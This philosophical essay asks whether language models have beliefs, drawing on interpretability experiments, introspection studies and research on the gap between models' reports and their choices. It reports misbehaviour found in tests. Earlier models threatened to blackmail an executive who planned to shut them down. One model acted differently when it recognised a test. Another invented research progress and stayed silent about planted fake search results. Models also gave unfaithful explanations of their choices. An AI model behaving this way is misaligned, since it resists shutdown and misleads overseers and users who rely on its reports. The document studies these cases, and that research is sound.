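Whether a change in a model's answers counts against its having a belief depends on what caused the change. If a user gives the model new test results for a patient, its estimate of her risk should change. If the user asks it to play a monk, what it says about the sun should change, but any belief it has about the sun should not. If the user only rewords a question, the model's answer should stay the same.

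Rewording seems to be less of a problem than it was. Smolin and Wilder found that equivalent instructions worded differently had noticeably different effects on weaker models, but these differences largely disappeared in the strongest ones. However, they didn't test what happens when a model role-plays.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider one response to role-play, that models have stable beliefs but don't always say what they believe, perhaps because they always aim to please the user. This may be true, but it could explain away any inconsistency, so it needs independent support. Suppose a model is playing a quack who insists that bleach is a harmless tonic, and the user writes that her child has really just drunk some. If the model dropped the role and told her to call an ambulance, this would suggest that it had represented bleach as dangerous all along. Researchers could also check whether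 its activations still represented "bleach is dangerous" as true while it spoke as the quack.

Another difficulty is that a model's weights do not change during a conversation. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that people believe something only if they can change their minds in response to strong evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do respond to evidence within a conversation, for example by getting better at a task after seeing a few examples. A correction also stays in the text of the conversation, so it can affect every later reply. It works like a belief that lasts until the conversation ends, but the weights stay the same, so the model may repeat the old mistake in a new conversation.

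### Learning to talk like a believer

People often write sentences like "I think it will rain", so a system that learns to predict what people write will produce similar sentences whether or not it believes anything. Such sentences are therefore very weak evidence that it has beliefs. Suppose the initial probability that a model has beliefs is 0.5. If a model with beliefs would talk this way 99 per cent of the time, and a model without beliefs 97 per cent of the time, hearing it talk this way raises the probability only to about 0.505.

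This problem doesn't arise for rats, because a rat that stops pressing a lever after coming to dislike the food can't be imitating stories about agents that act on their beliefs.

But the objection doesn't show that models lack beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that what a process rewards does not determine how a system achieves it. Evolution favours creatures that leave more descendants, and it has produced people who can often tell what is true. Similarly, a model might predict a physics textbook better if it represented some physics. Training also sometimes produces more than memorised answers. The Othello model did equally well on games from a part of the game tree that the researchers had left out of its training.

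A harder and more specific version of the objection is that a representation that seems to mark sentences as true might instead mark them as things the writer would say. A model that tracks the real board will predict Othello moves well, but people write many false things, and to predict what they will write, a model needs to represent what they think. Researchers can tell the two kinds of representation apart by using common misconceptions, or texts whose writers are clearly wrong.

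Researchers can also look at decisions that a model couldn't have copied. Its training text probably doesn't cover whether to accept a particular bet about a particular patient's kidneys. The model's training on text therefore weakens fluent talk as evidence of belief far more than it weakens coherent decisions about new cases.

Training may also help to determine what a model's states are about. Goldstein and Levinstein compare training to natural selection because it preserves arrangements of weights that reduce errors. On a view like Millikan's, a state could then represent Paris because tracking Paris helped the model to predict text. But whenever a state helped by tracking Paris, it also helped by tracking what people write about Paris. This resembles the problem of whether a word refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts, but the difference matters more here because what people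 write about a city can be false.

A model can sometimes use words in ways that no earlier writer did. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) discusses a case where a model uses a new name, "Marion Starlight", for Robespierre. Sentences in a library get their meaning only from their authors, but no author had used this name for Robespierre. One explanation is that the model intends the name to refer to him, which would also predict how it answers further questions about Marion Starlight. The article accepts that many other explanations are possible.

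Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, is more concerned about a model's contact with the world. A simple chatbot can't check whether the pot in front of us is full of water. Shanahan thinks we can be less cautious about using the word "belief" as systems gain cameras and other ways of finding things out. Many models can now interpret images and search the web, so this reason for doubt applies to them less than it did to earlier chatbots. A coding agent that runs a program, sees it fail and revises its plan is responding to something that happened as well as to what people have written.

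### Which thing would have the belief?

If a model seems to believe something, the believer could be the network of weights, a single conversation or the character that the model is playing. The same network can run thousands of conversations at once, and it may play a character, such as a monk, in some of them.

*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) suggests viewing the network as a simulator that generates many possible characters. On this view, asking what the network believes about the sun might be like asking what a theatre believes. The comparison seems to fit less well for facts like the location of Paris, which affect the network's output in almost every conversation.

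Chalmers thinks that when we talk to a language model, we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. This view fits beliefs that depend on what someone has said in that conversation. For example, if a user mentions that her sister has kidney disease, that information is available only in that conversation.

Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that a model's answers depend on both the network and the conversation. They had two models write five separate passages of reasoning about each case, and asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which passage preceded the answer. In a related test, answers given after one passage helped to predict decisions made after another, but usually less well than answers given after the same passage as the decision. Conversations with the same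 network seem to start from similar points, but the reasoning in each can lead to different conclusions.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that characters could be the ones with minds, and that they emerge from the interaction between the model and the user. In support, it suggests that even the characters two people act out in a game of Dungeons & Dragons have many of the marks of a mind by interpretationist standards. Many people will think this counts against interpretationism. When someone plays a wizard who believes in dragons, we can explain everything the wizard says by what the *player* believes and is pretending. To show that a model's character has beliefs of its own, we would need behaviour that we couldn't explain this way.

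Dana's case is puzzling because the same person denies the suspicion and counts the till again. If a model described a patient as healthy in one conversation and recommended screening her in another, that would not reveal an unconscious belief. It would be like Dana trusting her partner when her accountant did not. To find a model that resembled Dana, researchers would need to see both the denial and the conflicting decision in the same conversation, and make sure that the model wasn't just playing a role in either.

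## When a language model's reports and behaviour disagree

What Dana says about her partner differs from what her recounts suggest. A language model is in a similar position if it gives one reason for a choice but its other choices suggest a different one.

### Choices and stated reasons

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) gave models hundreds of choices between two options. In one version the options were drugs, and the model had to pick the one that would do more for a patient over five years. Each drug was rated low, medium or high on four attributes: efficacy, safety, durability and adherence. Each was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. Other versions were about public policies and software. In each version, the model chose an option and named the attribute that had mattered most.

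The researchers estimated how much each attribute affected a model's choices by fitting this formula to 400 problems:

logit(*p*) = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + *b*<sub>3</sub>*d*<sub>3</sub> + *b*<sub>4</sub>*d*<sub>4</sub>

Here *p* is the probability of choosing drug A, each *d* is the number of levels by which A beats B on one attribute, and each *b* is the weight of that attribute, except *b*<sub>0</sub>, which allows for a general tendency to choose A. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5, safety has a weight of 1, and *b*<sub>0</sub> is zero. If A is one level better on efficacy, B is two levels better on safety, and they are otherwise equal, efficacy contributes 1.5 in favour of A and safety 2 in favour of B. This makes *p* about 38 per cent, so the formula predicts that the model will choose B, mainly because of safety.

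Freedman and Toni tested four models, each with and without extended reasoning, on 100 new problems in each version. The formula correctly predicted 80.4 per cent of the models' choices, but the attribute the models named matched the one the formula picked out only 61.0 per cent of the time.

The other 39 per cent are not all mistakes, because when two attributes contributed almost equally, there may be no good answer to which mattered most. In the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, the models' answers differed from the formula's 42 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

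The researchers also examined 314 disagreements by removing attributes from the descriptions. Removing the attribute that the formula had picked out changed the model's choice in 59.2 per cent of cases, and removing the one the model had named changed it in 36.0 per cent. Some of these choices would probably have changed anyway, because in the main experiment two runs of the same problem, often with the options or attributes in a different order, led to different choices about 27 per cent of the time. So the formula seems to have been better than the models at identifying what they were responding to.

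The researchers then started new conversations with the same models and asked them to score how decisive each attribute was, without making a choice. In 61.3 per cent of cases, the top-scoring attribute matched the formula's. Having just made a choice evidently gave a model no clear advantage in identifying the reason for it.

Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have a weak form of "superficial belief", a term based on Schwitzgebel's dispositional view of belief. But giving weight to safety could be a preference rather than a belief. Even if it is a belief, such as that safer drugs do more for patients, the models were asked what had mattered in a particular choice, not whether they accepted that belief. Like the shoppers who chose between identical stockings, a model could be wrong about what influenced its choice without being wrong about what it believes.

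Models seem better at reporting what they take to be true than why they chose something, since in Smolin and Wilder's experiments the strongest models' stated probabilities fitted their decisions well.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the size of the answer, while another computed its last digit, 5, from 6 + 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method children learn at school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

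The model's report was wrong, but this doesn't mean it had an unconscious belief about how it adds. A system can follow a method without representing that it does so, just as the chess program brings its queen out early without representing that aim. The estimate and the last digit carry information, but it is like the information about retinal images that people's visual systems use. It helps produce an answer, and nothing suggests that the model could use it to draw conclusions about its own arithmetic.

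We could test this by asking the model what mistakes it is likely to make. If its estimate were too high, it might answer 105, which would be an odd mistake for someone carrying the 1. A model that believed it added by estimating could predict that mistake. If it predicted only the mistakes schoolchildren make, the estimating process would be subdoxastic, and the model's description of the school method would be an error.

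### What a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which of its internal states a model can report. For each word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of activations makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later, on average across a thousand texts. Because this is an average, a pattern can be active when the model is not about to say the word but could if asked. They call the states made up of a few of these patterns the "J-space". Usually about 25 patterns are active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

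In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was active just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced this pattern with the one for "rugby", the model said "Rugby".

They also split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the representation's variance. But when they swapped this part for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the part outside, at the same strength, had this effect in only 5 per cent, and even that effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the change from spreading into the J-space. So a model can have a lot of information about something in a form that barely affects what it reports.

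The researchers compare one of their results to blindsight. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage whose lines have a fixed width, it breaks lines in about the right place, so it must be keeping track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the J-space while it did this, and replacing the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, number patterns appeared and the model answered 46. The same replacement then changed its answer to 65.

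This is less like blindsight than it seems. D.B. kept saying he saw nothing however often researchers asked, but the model could give the length as soon as someone asked for it. If the model believed the line had 46 characters, that belief was unconscious only in the way Kai's belief about snails was unconscious while he was thinking of other things.

The researchers created a closer parallel to Dana by giving the model a Spanish passage and replacing the model's pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then described the passage as French. It named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

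The model's answers and its writing therefore depended on different states. However, the state that kept it writing in Spanish did not affect its conclusions about authors or currencies, so that state was poorly integrated and more like a speaker's knowledge of grammar than a belief. The state the model reported did combine with its other knowledge.

Other results suggest that reportability and integration go together, as Stich suspected they usually do in people. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. In 90 such problems, swapping the J-space part of the unspoken step changed the final answer to match the swap in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the rest changed it in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant J-space patterns fixed. So beliefs that a model uses in reasoning but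 can't report may be rare.

But the method may make such beliefs look rarer than they are. The researchers identified the J-space by looking for patterns linked to single words and word fragments, so they could miss a thought that needs a whole phrase. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, write that the study changed partly in response to their questions, but this is not a replication by another laboratory.

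A model may also store the same information in more than one form. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found in *Slot Machines* that when a model reads about one person and then another, it keeps a copy of the first person's traits with its representation of the second. It uses this copy to work out, for example, whether the two people's traits conflict, but it answers questions like "Is anyone in the story tall?" from its original representation of the first person, not from the copy. So researchers who find information that a model can't report from one place need to check whether it can report the same information from another.

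The J-space experiments concern only one of Block's two senses of "conscious", availability for reasoning and report. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether there is anything it is like to be in these states. They found that suppressing the most active J-space patterns made a model describe its own experience in flatter, more mechanical language. But this also happened when the model described someone else's experience, such as a person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. The J-space seems to help models write about experience, which they could do whether or not they had any experience themselves.

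### Recognising a test without saying so

Developers often test models in invented situations, and a model may behave better if it recognises that the situation is a test. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), some earlier Claude models threatened to blackmail the executive, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. Gurnee and colleagues found that patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active in Sonnet 4.5 as it read the emails, before it had written anything.

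They then removed these patterns and similar ones, such as those for "simulation" and "experiment". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs with the patterns in place, and in 13 of 180 without them. It still refused in the other 167, usually because it judged blackmail to be wrong.

This is a better candidate for an unconscious belief than the process behind the addition, because "This situation is a test" can be true or false, and taking it to be true could affect many different decisions. But the patterns usually lead to a report. The model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test in 71 per cent of the ordinary runs, compared with 3 per cent when the researchers removed the patterns. In the other 29 per cent of ordinary runs, the model didn't mention a test, but that is not the same as denying it. To find out whether the model would deny it, the researchers would have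 had to ask, just as Dana's friend has to ask whether she suspects her partner.

It is also unclear whether these patterns amount to a belief. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a system with active concepts of killing and humans could be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Likewise, an active concept of "fake" could be part of the thought that the emails are fake, or of a question about whether they are. Removing the patterns shows that they affect the model's behaviour, but not which of these thoughts they belong to. It would help to see whether the model also showed other signs of treating the emails as fake, such as less concern for the people in them.

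### Can models detect their own states?

A model can describe itself correctly without introspection. For example, it might say that it is a neural network because it was trained to say so. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) therefore sets three conditions for introspection besides accuracy. First, the description must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. Second, this dependence must be internal, which excludes a model that works out its state by reading what it has already written. Third, the model must in some way register that it is in the state before it says so.

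To test for this, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it responded to a request like "Tell me about dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the resulting pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an "injected thought". To succeed, the model had to say that it detected one before mentioning the word, and then identify the word correctly.

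Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when Lindsey inserted the pattern at the best strength and at the best point in the model's calculation. It never claimed to detect anything in 100 trials with nothing inserted. Inserting patterns also didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions that it would normally answer no. In another version, Lindsey invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention the word without claiming a detection. It still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

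Even so, the model failed in about four trials out of five. Given the pattern for "ocean", it denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. The inserted concept was affecting its answer even though the model did not report it. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the inserted concept.

In a similar experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, the model reported the inserted concept in more than half of the trials. But the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, which said that it had detected a thought, so the model only had to say which one. That seems easier than noticing a thought.

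Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model can tell which of its words it meant to produce. When he put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. But if he had also inserted the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so the model must have been using its internal states to answer. Inserting a pattern can also mislead the model, since it claimed an intention that Lindsey had planted.

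Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to choose the riskier of two options, using examples that never described these choices as risk-seeking. Afterwards, the model described itself as willing to take risks. Similarly, models they trained to write insecure code described their code as insecure. The models had no examples of their behaviour in the conversation when they answered, so they could not have inferred it from there. However, the training might have changed their choices and their descriptions of themselves separately. Lindsey notes that most studies like this one have not examined activations, so we don't know how the models' claims relate to their internal states.

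Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) report one of the strongest sceptical results. They asked 21 models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. If a model could introspect on its knowledge of language, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a very similar model's. The researchers found no evidence of this. The models often answered correctly, but they could have done so using their knowledge of English, without introspection.

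These results are compatible with Lindsey's, because a model may sometimes detect a strong, unexpected idea in its activations without special access to what it has learned about grammar or to how it adds numbers.

### Why a report might be wrong

A model may misreport a state because it has no access to that state, because it is imitating how people explain themselves, or because it is deliberately hiding something. Lack of access and imitation often go together. In the addition case, lack of access would explain why the model didn't describe its real method, and imitation would explain why it described the one taught in school.

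Researchers can test whether a model lacks access to one of its states by changing the state and seeing whether the model's report changes. Suppose a model says it added two numbers by carrying the 1, when it used another method. If researchers altered the model so that it did carry the 1, and its description stayed the same, the description would be correct but would still not depend on the method. Researchers can also check whether another model, given the same information, describes the first model's behaviour just as well. If it does, the first model's report doesn't show that it has access to anything the other model lacks.

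If models explain themselves by imitating people, they should leave out causes that people would not think to mention. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested this by showing models example questions in which the correct answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, but they hardly ever mentioned the pattern in their explanations. They argued for the answer as if they had worked it out from the question. We could also train a model on text in which people describe adding in some other way. If the model then described its own method differently but still calculated the same way, imitation would be the best explanation.

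But the experiment with "bread" shows that imitation can't explain every report. What models say about themselves can also affect what they do. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. They then gave it transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, and asked for a progress summary but not for a reflection. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average dishonesty fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 after it. Removing J-space patterns for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. The training seems to have changed the model's behaviour by changing states it could report.

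A false report is deliberate only if the model represents the truth in a form it could report and something like an aim of concealing that truth affects what it says. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched the web for recent AI research and received results that Anthropic had made up. As it read them, patterns for "fake", "injection" and "fraud" became active. It then told the user about research progress that it had invented, without mentioning the results.

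The model evidently recognised that something was wrong and didn't say so. But developers train models not to act on text planted to manipulate them, so it may have left out the results from habit. And it may have invented the progress because it had to write something, rather than to mislead anyone. We would have better evidence that it was hiding the results if it admitted to seeing them when it had nothing to lose, but denied it when admitting it would have had bad consequences.

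Gurnee and colleagues also found what they call an internal objection that a model does not voice. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then started a reply for it that chose the outcome it had rejected. The pattern for "BUT" became strongly active, yet in 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for the rejected outcome. When they instead started its reply with a factual error, it argued for the error only 3 per cent of the time. The model may have been hiding its preference, or it may have learned to correct false statements but continue arguing for opinions it had begun to express.

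Only some of these explanations leave room for an unconscious belief. A model that deliberately hid its view that a situation was a test would be like Dana if she consciously suspected her partner and lied about it. Suppose instead that a model denied that the situation was a test when it had nothing to gain by denying it, and that no J-space pattern explained its careful behaviour. If researchers then found another state that made it treat the emails as invented, distrust every name in them and expect someone to grade its reply, that state would be much more like Dana's suspicion. None of these experiments has found such a state.
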